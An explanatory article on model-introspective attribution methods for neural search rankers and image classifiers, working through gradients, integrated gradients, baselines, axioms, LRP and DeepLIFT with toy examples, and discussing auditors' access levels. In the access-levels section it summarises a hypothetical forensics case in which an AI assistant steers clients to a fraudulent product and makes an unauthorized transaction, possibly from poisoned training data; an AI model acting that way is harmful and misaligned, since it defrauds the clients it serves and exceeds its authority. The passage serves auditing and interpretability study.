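# Explaining predictions with gradients and attention weights, and the cost of needing access to the model's internals

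## What it means to explain a prediction from inside the model

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction says why the input produced it. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by how much it drove the prediction. Some methods compute the scores by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Others read the numbers inside the model, which requires someone to supply those internals or at least let a program run on them. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, call the second group model-introspective.

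### A page scores 9.37

*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the search query "can you do yoga from a chair" as its running example. The search engine's ranker gives a page titled "10 Yoga Poses You Can Do in a Chair" a relevance score of 9.37, gives the runner-up 9.34, and lists the pages in order of score. The page's text alone doesn't show which words produced the 9.37. "Yoga" and "chair" are the obvious guess, but the ranker might be giving a higher score for the "10", because numbered lists did well in its training data.

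The ranker is a neural network. It splits the query and the page into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes those numbers through a stack of layers that multiply, add and reshape them to produce a single number. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every search. DRAGON, a small text-retrieval model that Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) study in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, has about 110 million parameters. An activation is a value that the network computes for one input, so a query about yoga and a query about rail strikes produce different activations from the same parameters.

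A logit is the raw score a model gives a class or token before conversion to a probability. The top page's 9.37 is a similar raw score. It can be greater than 1, and it means little unless compared with other pages' scores. The usual conversion raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. If the only two candidates score 9.37 and 9.34, this gives 50.7% and 49.3%, so the top page's lead is thin.

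The gradient lists how fast the final score changes with a very slight increase in each input number. If raising one of the numbers that stand for "yoga" by 0.01 raises the score by 0.005, the rate for that number is 0.5. One backward pass through the network computes all the rates together, without changing the numbers one at a time. That pass uses the parameters and the activations, so only a program with access to both can run it.

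Feature attribution boils this down to one score per feature. In the notation of Randl and colleagues, slightly simplified, the ranker is a function $f$ of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and an attribution is a list $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ in which $\beta_i$ describes the impact of $x_i$ on the output. They also ask for additivity:

$$f(x) - f(x^0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i$$

Here $x^0$ is the baseline, the reference input against which the method measures contributions. It could be, for instance, the same text with a placeholder for unknown words in every slot. If the ranker gave that blank text a score of 2.00 (an invented figure), the scores of the actual words would have to add up to 7.37. Word scores that don't add up this way can still put the words in order, but 0.8 for "chair" no longer means 0.8 points of relevance.

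### Perturbing the input, or reading the model

Anand and colleagues sort attribution methods by what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only its inputs and outputs. The simplest is ablation, which deletes a word such as "yoga" from the page, runs the ranker again and records the drop in score. LIME is more elaborate. It fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original on inputs close to a given one. Singh and Anand (2018) adapted LIME to search in *EXS*. Their system made 2,000 altered copies of a document by deleting random words and ran each copy through the ranker. In one version, a copy counted as relevant if it still outscored the last document on the results list. A linear model fitted to these labels supplied the word scores. For the query "Rail Strikes" and an Associated Press news story, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour of the document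 and "jimmy" counted against it. The procedure would run just as well on a ranker that isn't a neural network.

The survey defines model-introspective methods as requiring white-box access, which means access to the model's internals. Most of them use gradients. Some use attention weights instead. An attention layer mixes information from several positions in the text, and each position's weight is its share of the mix, between 0 and 1. Several gradient methods also run altered inputs through the model, but they aren't model-agnostic because they still need access to its internals.

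Explaining a prediction from inside the model may pick out different words than explaining it from outside. *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (2019) compared DeepSHAP with LIME on neural rankers and found that their explanations differed considerably. DeepSHAP scores input words by comparing the activations for the real document with those for a reference document. According to Anand and colleagues, the most important words overlapped heavily for some choices of reference document and hardly at all for others. This disagreement does not show which explanation is wrong, or whether both are.

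Randl and colleagues favor explanations computed from a model's internal state. They argue that these are directly tied to the function they explain, whereas explanations inferred from inputs and outputs are only statistically correct. They use both kinds to explain a system that pairs a retriever, which finds documents, with a language model that writes an answer from them. For the retriever, they use integrated gradients, a gradient method whose running time does not grow with the number of tokens. For the language model, they use only inputs and outputs to estimate Shapley values, which measure what each document adds across all possible subsets of the documents. They chose this method even though they had the weights of every model they tested, because they wanted one that would still work if the design of language models changed. With only a few documents per question, the number of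 extra runs was manageable.

Model-agnostic methods also differ in how much access they have, which matters for search engines. *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018) separates weak agnosticism, where the explainer sees each document's relevance score, from strong agnosticism, where it sees only the order of the results. Someone who sees only a results page is in the strongly agnostic position and doesn't know that the top page scored 9.37. If deleting a word from that page lowers its score by 0.02, it still outscores the page below it, at 9.34, so the order doesn't change.

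### Where the terms come from

The original argument for model-agnostic methods was about freedom in choosing a model and had little to do with secrecy. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) compares these methods with models simple enough for a person to read, such as a short set of rules or a decision tree. Rules that short are too crude to judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately. When the model is treated as a black box, its builders can use whatever works, including deep networks, and explain it afterwards.

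The term "model introspective" comes from the same debate, but its meaning has shifted from models a person can read to methods with access to a model's internals. In June 2018, Singh and Anand's *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data* distinguished models whose training procedure the explainer knows from models the explainer can only use as a black box, but it did not use the term. By September, their *EXS* applied it to decision trees, rules, additive models and attention-based networks, which have components that a person can meaningfully inspect. This excluded arbitrary neural networks. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) included them by applying the term to methods that have access to the parameters and assign importance through "gradient flows" or attention values. The 2022 survey puts "white-box"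 in brackets beside the term. Randl and colleagues call the same two families intrinsic and extrinsic.

Computer vision had already given "introspective explanation" a different meaning. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. If a model identifies the bird in a photograph as a Western Grebe, a water bird, an introspective explanation would mention the high activation of some filter in the network, while a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. They built a system that writes justifications because they reasoned that people who know nothing about vision networks can use them. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, adopt the distinction and illustrate it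 with a picture of a skier. The introspective explanation is that the model focused on a particular region when it decided, and the justification is that the skier is on a snowy hill wearing skis.

The distinction is much older than neural rankers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, credits Swartout's XPLAIN system of 1983 as one of the first to make it, and warns that a justification may be meant to win the user over. In the review's example, the justification is that "the best physicians in the country" supplied the input. A user who accepts the system on those grounds has learnt nothing about how it works or where it fails.

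Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, contrast introspective explanations with rationalizations, which justify behaviour "in a post-hoc manner". Anand and colleagues use "post-hoc" for every method that explains an already trained model, including model-introspective ones. In their terms, a gradient computed for the yoga page after the ranker has scored it is both post-hoc and introspective, which sounds contradictory in the vision researchers' terms. "Introspective" in information retrieval concerns what the explainer can read, whereas in vision it concerns whether the explanation is an account of the decision process at all. A system with full access to its own internals can still produce a justification instead of such an account.

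### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Regulators mostly care about faithfulness. NIST, the US standards institute, asks for "explanation accuracy", meaning that the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process (quoted in Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

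Faithfulness and plausibility seem to diverge in a model by Park and colleagues. The model names the activity in a photograph, then writes a sentence justifying its answer, and it produces an attention map at each step. The first map determines which image regions feed the decision, and the second determines which regions feed the sentence. The second map has no part in choosing the answer, because the decision has already been made. The researchers had crowd workers mark the regions that best justify the correct answer, with three sets of markings for each of 500 test images, and measured how far each map was from those markings. On their dataset of human activities, the second map was closer to the human markings than the first. The second map is therefore better for showing people evidence they will agree with, but they recommend the first for understanding and debugging the model.

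Whether even the decision map is faithful depends on how far one trusts attention weights, which is itself disputed. The two maps can also be closer than this. On a second dataset, made up of questions about images, they had a rank correlation of about 0.46, which Park and colleagues count as high alignment.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure, and this can skew what researchers test. Kim and colleagues set out to build introspective explanations for a driving network, so they tied the text generator to the image regions that the controller had weighted. To train and grade the text, they used explanations from annotators who watched 6,984 dashcam videos and imagined being driving instructors. They acknowledge that such explanations are often an observer's rationalizations, and no one can ask the controller for the real reason. A closer match with the annotators' explanations is therefore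 mainly evidence of plausibility. Anand and colleagues make the same complaint about written explanations of search results, because reference answers that people write without regard to the model can test only whether an explanation is plausible. For the yoga page, a heatmap that highlighted "yoga" and "chair" would satisfy nearly everyone, even if the ranker had relied on the "10".

### Who can see what

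Casper and colleagues borrow three levels of access from software testing and computer security. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind the output or selected activations. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to train the model further. They add a hybrid, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model remotely but cannot copy the parameters. For feature attribution, the hybrid works almost as well as full white-box access, because computing a gradient on the developer's server doesn't change its value.

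*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary incident in which each party has a different level of access. A financial advice firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The company that made the model has white-box access and can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The advice firm has what the paper calls grey-box access, which covers the logs, the prompts, the documents the assistant retrieved and the record of its actions. The regulator has the inputs and outputs, plus whatever the model's maker agrees to share.

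Their definition of grey-box access differs from that of Casper and colleagues, which is more useful for attribution. Logs and prompts are evidence about the deployment, but they contain no activations or gradients, so neither the advice firm, which has these records, nor the regulator can compute a gradient.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the levels of access by what an investigator can obtain rather than by role, since the same party may have different access in different incidents. A university researcher who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it, and Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation has historically used such open models. As of January 2024, as far as the public knew, the outside auditors whom developers had allowed to examine proprietary systems worked with black-box access and limited documentation.

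Gradient and attention methods require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. Singh and colleagues offered model-agnostic attribution as a way to work within this limit, since it lets an auditor examine a ranking model while its owner keeps business secrets private. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should get more access when an audit is meant to be more thorough.

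## What a gradient says about a feature

Most model-introspective methods start from the gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient itself as an explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the probability the model gives to a class, with respect to the input features. The sign of each entry shows whether slightly increasing the corresponding feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

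A gradient describes the model at one input and can be quite different at another. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one species of iris, *Iris versicolor*, from two others by the length and width of its petals and sepals. The gradients showed that petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but that *Iris setosa* had petals too small for *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* had petals too large. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have put petal size at the top without showing this difference. The classifier decided by a vote among a flower's four nearest neighbours in the training data, which gives no usable gradient, so the researchers fitted a smooth surrogate model to its predictions and used the surrogate's gradient.

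### A forward pass and a backward pass

A neural network needs no surrogate, because a program can compute its gradient directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for an image classifier. A function of two features is enough to show the procedure:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output of $f$ equals the sum of the two features until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1.

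Suppose the input is (0.3, 0.2). The forward pass runs the model on this input. The features add up to 0.5, the ReLU receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and returns it unchanged, and the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The program keeps these intermediate values because it needs them to compute the gradient in the backward pass.

Someone then has to choose which output to explain. The toy function has only one, but the classifier that Simonyan and colleagues studied had 1,000, one per class. They used a class's raw score instead of its probability, since a class can also become more probable when the scores of other classes fall. For a search engine's ranker, the natural choice is the relevance score, such as the yoga page's 9.37. To explain why that page beat the runner-up, a program could compute the gradient of the 0.03 gap between their scores with respect to the words of the query, which both pages share.

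The backward pass works from the output to the inputs, multiplying the rates of the steps. The last step subtracts the ReLU's result from 1, so its rate is −1. The ReLU has a rate of 1 when it passes a positive number through. The first step subtracts each feature from 1, so its rate is also −1. The product is 1 for both features, so adding 0.01 to either would add 0.01 to the output. In a large network, many routes connect an input number to the output, so the program multiplies the rates along each route and adds up the products.

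The case for reading these rates as importance comes from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, $I$ is the image, and the weights $w$ are the gradient. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so each pixel has three gradient values. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's score.

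The maps they got from this tend to highlight the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had been trained only on image labels, not boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to image labels. So the gradient carries information about where the object is. This is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, because a box around the object counts as correct even if the network also relies on the background.

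### One score per word

The ranker represents a word such as "chair" by its embedding, a list of numbers. The word itself can't be raised by 0.01, but each of these numbers can, and the backward pass returns a rate for each one. A program then has to reduce these rates to one score. It can keep the largest rate, as with the colours of a pixel, or multiply each rate by the corresponding embedding number and add up the products. The table shows both methods for two tokens of the yoga page, with invented numbers and embeddings of three numbers instead of several hundred.

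| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Largest rate | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 1, −1, 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2, 1, −1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

"Chair" is twice as important as "10" when importance is measured by the largest rate, but less important when it is measured by the sum of products. Two people could therefore read the same gradient from the same ranker and disagree about whether the ranker relied on the "10".

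For text, the gradient describes how the prediction changes very close to the embedding of "chair", where there is usually no other word. Replacing "chair" with "stool" moves the embedding much farther, and the gradient may predict the effect poorly.

When a language model writes text, the output to explain is the logit of the next token, and the explanation has to be computed again for every token. Huang and Chan (2026) compare several gradient methods on Llama and Mistral models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and warn that noise can build up over successive tokens.

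### Sensitivity and contribution

The two scores in the table disagree because the largest rate measures sensitivity and the sum of products estimates contribution. Sensitivity is how much the model's score would change if the word's embedding changed, and contribution is how much of that score the word produced.

The difference between sensitivity and contribution is easiest to see in a linear model. If an insurer adds £300 to a premium for each past claim and £2 for each year of the driver's age, the premium is far more sensitive to claims than to age. But for a 50-year-old with no claims, age contributes £100 and claims contribute nothing. This driver needs the contributions to understand why the premium is so high, and the sensitivity to work out how much a claim would add to it.

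Gradient times input carries the same multiplication over to networks:

$$\beta_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a reasonable starting point, since people who debug linear models already multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For the toy function at (0.3, 0.2), the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up exactly to the output of 0.5.

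Multiplying the gradient by the input hides any pixel whose value is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. They also suspect that some of the sharpness of these maps comes from the image itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

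The sign of a gradient can also be hard to interpret, because it can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. The gradient tends to be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, though both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by ignoring the sign. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white, because a positive gradient then does indicate evidence for the class.

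The blind spot arises because multiplying by the input treats zero as the absence of a feature. Recent work on language models often makes the point of comparison explicit. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that scores components inside the model. This version multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's value on the real input and its value on a second input chosen for comparison.

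### Smoother maps and coarser maps

Maps of the plain gradient look speckled. When Smilkov and colleagues changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, the network still classified it correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel varied widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. They found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked best and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because no one knows what the correct map is, so the maps may have become more plausible without becoming more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise to copies whose values fall outside the valid range.

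*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer and takes the gradient there. This layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern, such as part of an object, and records roughly where it occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient over it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero, which discards the evidence against a class. For the networks the paper describes, the resulting map has only 14 × 14 cells, but it separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covered only the cat, whereas pixel-level methods gave nearly identical maps for both animals.

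### Where the gradient is zero

At the input (2, 1), the toy function's features add up to 3, so the ReLU receives −2 and returns 0, and the output is 1. A ReLU's rate is 0 when it receives a negative number, because changing that number slightly still leaves the result at 0. The backward pass multiplies by this 0, so both gradients are 0, and gradient times input is also 0 for both features.

With both features at zero, the output would have been 0, so the features produced the 1, yet the gradient for each is zero. This is saturation, where the model has so much evidence that slightly more or less makes no difference. For example, one more or one fewer mention of chairs might not change a ranker's score for a page that mentions them a dozen times.

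The zeros are correct as sensitivities, since the output at (2.01, 1) is still 1, and are misleading only if read as contributions. SmoothGrad doesn't help here, because the function is also flat at noisy copies close to (2, 1). A model-agnostic method can have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME doesn't guarantee that its altered copies of the input will fall outside the flat region. Even removing either feature entirely leaves the output unchanged, since it is 1 at both (0, 1) and (2, 0).

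### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the input. They start at a baseline $x'$, move in a straight line to the input $x$, and compute

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input. The method is called integrated gradients.

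With (0, 0) as the baseline for the input (2, 1), the points on the line between them are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and their features add up to $3\alpha$. Both gradients are 1 until this sum reaches 1, at $\alpha = 1/3, and 0 from there on, so each averages 1/3 along the line. Multiplying this average by each feature's change from the baseline gives scores of 2/3 for the first feature and 1/3 for the second. The scores add up to 1, which is the full rise in output from 0 to 1.

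In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the toy function's scores are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. With 200 points, the scores are 0.66 and 0.33. Since the correct total is known in advance, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. They usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the correct total.

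The method has helped to find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to several atoms that were bonded to different neighbours. This seemed wrong, and the researchers traced it to an architecture that didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. Checking the scores against the network's design, as they did here, is safer than treating the scores as conclusive.

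### The baseline is part of the question

If the baseline moves to (1, 0) and the function and input stay the same, the output at the baseline is already 1. The points on the line are now $(1 + \alpha, \alpha)$, and their features add up to more than 1 for every $\alpha > 0$, where the gradient is 0. Both features therefore score 0, which matches the difference in output between the input and the baseline, since both outputs are 1.

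Both answers are correct, but they address different questions. Using (0, 0) as the baseline explains why the output is 1 when it would be 0 without any evidence. The baseline (1, 0) already has enough evidence for an output of 1, so the input changes nothing relative to it. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a heatmap.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline for explaining an elephant, the explanation could pick up traces of the altered picture. For photographs, they use a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but black tends to show edges more cleanly. However, a black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball,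 because a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the photograph doesn't change between them and gets an attribution of 0.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No word has this embedding, so nobody could type the baseline as a text. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes all zeros the limit of unimportance. For a translation model, the paper keeps the markers for the start and end of the sentence and sets everything else to zero.

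Search has no obvious equivalent of the black image. *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, by Fernando, Singh and Anand, tests how much the choice matters. DeepSHAP isn't integrated gradients, but its reference document is also a baseline. The researchers tried five kinds:

- tokens that the ranker doesn't know
- very common words
- words that are unlikely in the documents retrieved for the query
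- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from near the bottom of the top 1,000

One study explained the top three results for 50 difficult queries on three neural rankers. When the reference input changed, the lists of important words usually overlapped by less than half.

One query was "cult lifestyles", and one document described clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. "Cult" came first whatever the reference. When the reference consisted of unknown tokens, the next words were "followers", "black" and "fraternities". When it was a document from the bottom of the search results, they were "numbers", "english" and "college". The two lists of ten words had only "cult" in common. Both could be reasonable answers, because a document retrieved for the same query may already share some of the words that make this one relevant,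 and the comparison would then favour the words that differ between the two.

Even the "blank" document differed across the three rankers. One turns an unknown token into zeros, another uses the average of all its word embeddings, and the third filters such tokens out. Fernando and colleagues looked for the best reference by comparing the DeepSHAP lists with LIME's, but none was consistently best. They used LIME because no true explanation was available, so we can't tell which list is right from its agreement with LIME.

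### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients more by argument than by experiment. In every experiment they could think of, a bad result could have come from the explanation method, the model, or the unnatural inputs the test created. So they wrote down axioms, properties that any attribution method should have.

Under the **sensitivity** axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. In the toy function, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, but the first feature's gradient at (2, 0) is 0. The axiom therefore rules out the plain gradient and gradient times input. It also rules out guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which alter the backward pass at each ReLU to get sharper pictures.

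**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This is the additivity that Randl and colleagues ask for. It rules out scores that rank features but don't measure how much each one contributes. It also makes the sensitivity axiom redundant, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's score must equal the whole difference in output.

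**Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, the scores must be the same for both. Sundararajan and colleagues build such a pair:

$$g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$
$$h = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

For the input (3, 1), both networks return 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use special rules to pass scores back through the layers, violate the axiom because they give different scores for $g$ and $h$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values) among the methods that satisfy it.

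Because integrated gradients is implementation invariant, its scores depend only on how the model maps inputs to outputs. Access to the internals makes these scores quick to compute, but someone without access could in principle estimate them with enough queries. The method also can't distinguish two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations, so studying those computations requires another method.

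The three axioms don't single out one method. A program could go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by raising one feature all the way and then the other, and whichever it raised first would get all the credit. Either order satisfies all three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that are interchangeable and have equal values, but an average over several paths can do this too. Shapley values average over all the orders in which features can change, which gives each feature half the credit here. The researchers concede that choosing between this result and the straight line's seems somewhat subjective.

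| Method, for the input (2, 1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when one feature is set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing the first feature wouldn't lower the output at all, although a reader might expect its score of 2/3 to mean a drop of 2/3. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and others that extends this problem to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Methods with both properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model would behave if the input were a little different, though they don't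 always fail. The axioms ensure that the credit adds up, but separate tests are needed to show whether the scores predict the model's behaviour.

### What a backward pass costs

A backward pass takes computation comparable to a forward pass because it goes through the same layers once in reverse. For a page of 300 tokens with 768 numbers per embedding, one backward pass replaces 230,400 extra runs of the ranker, one for each input number. Most outsiders couldn't make those runs because a search box accepts words, not embeddings.

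The plain gradient and gradient times input each take one forward and one backward pass. Grad-CAM takes slightly less computation because its backward pass stops partway. SmoothGrad needs a backward pass for each noisy copy, so about 50. Integrated gradients needs one for each point on the line, usually 20 to 300, although Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for the translation model because it was highly nonlinear. The points are independent, so a computer can process many together. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, and changing them one at a time in a single order already takes 10,000 runs.

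Longer outputs take more computation to explain. Explaining every token of a 200-token answer takes 200 backward passes with the plain gradient, or 20,000 with the gradient computed at 100 points for each token. Researchers face the same trade-off when they score a model's internal components instead of its input words. One backward pass covers all the components, while swapping in a different value for each and rerunning the model takes one forward pass per component. Arora and colleagues warn that the gradient method can miss components that change the output when their values are swapped.

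## Passing relevance back layer by layer

The ordinary backward pass multiplies rates of change, which describe only the effects of very small changes. Some methods use different rules for the pass. They divide the output among the neurons in the layer below, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and continue down to the input. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) favour LRP for large networks, where plain gradients tend to be noisy.

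### Dividing up the output

LRP calls a neuron's share of the output its relevance. The basic rule for passing relevance down one layer is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$'s total. If it supplied three quarters of that total, it gets three quarters of neuron $j$'s relevance. The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, amounts to completeness applied at every layer.

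A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to try the rule:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

At the input (3, 1), $h_1$ is 4, $h_2$ is 2 and the output is 8. Each neuron contributes 4 of the 8, so each starts with a relevance of 4. The first neuron's total came from 3 + 1, so it passes back 3 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The second neuron's total came from 3 − 1 = 2, so the inputs' shares are 3/2 and −1/2, and it passes back 6 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The scores are therefore 9 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, which add up to the output of 8.

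Gradient times input gives the same scores, because the gradient at this point is (3, −1). The two methods agree on any network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, so the basic rule has the same problem with saturation. In the saturated function from earlier, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), the ReLU returns 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and the features receive none.

Most of the practical interest is in variants of the rule. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which shrinks the scores from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. At (3, 2.9), $h_2$ is 0.1 and its relevance is 0.2, but the basic rule passes back 6 and −5.8. Adding 0.1 to the denominator halves these to 3 and −2.9. This reduces noise but loses half of the neuron's relevance, since the scores now add up to 0.1. The γ-rule gives positive weights extra influence. If positive weights count double,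 $h_2$ at (3, 1) passes back 4.8 and −0.8 instead of 6 and −2.

### Same output, different scores

When γ is very large, the γ-rule in effect keeps only the positive contributions. Since $x_2$ lowered $h_2$, all of that neuron's relevance now goes to $x_1$. The first neuron still passes back 3 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, so the scores are 7 and 1. They add up to 8, as they do under the basic rule.

Near (3, 1), both ReLUs pass their inputs unchanged, so $f$ simplifies to $(x_1 + x_2) + 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$. A single-layer network could compute $3x_1 - x_2$. In that network, the contributions at (3, 1) are 9 and −1, and the positive rule assigns the whole output of 8 to $x_1$.

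| Network, at (3, 1) | Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Basic | 9 | −1 |
| One layer | Basic | 9 | −1 |
| Two layers | Positive only | 7 | 1 |
| One layer | Positive only | 8 | 0 |

These two networks differ on other inputs, such as (1, 3), where the first returns 4 and the second returns 0. But if we delete the ReLUs from the first network, the two agree on every input, and the positive rule still gives 7 and 1 for one and 8 and 0 for the other. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 9 and −1 for all three networks.

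The positive rule's score of 1 for $x_2$ reflects the 1 that $x_2$ added to $h_1$. The rule leaves out the larger effect in the other direction, through $h_2$, so setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the output from 8 to 9 even though the score is positive. The score can be used as a record of support inside this particular network, but not to predict what happens when the feature changes.

### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

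DeepLIFT, published by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2017, deals with saturation by comparing the input with a reference. At each ReLU, it replaces the rate with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. For the saturated function, moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input (2, 1) changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−3, or 1/3. Multiplying it by the features' changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

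Integrated gradients gave the same answer but needed many points along the line, whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass and one extra forward pass for the reference. The two methods can disagree in deeper networks, where DeepLIFT's scores may depend on how the network computes its function. DeepSHAP, which Fernando and colleagues tried on neural rankers, builds on DeepLIFT's rules.

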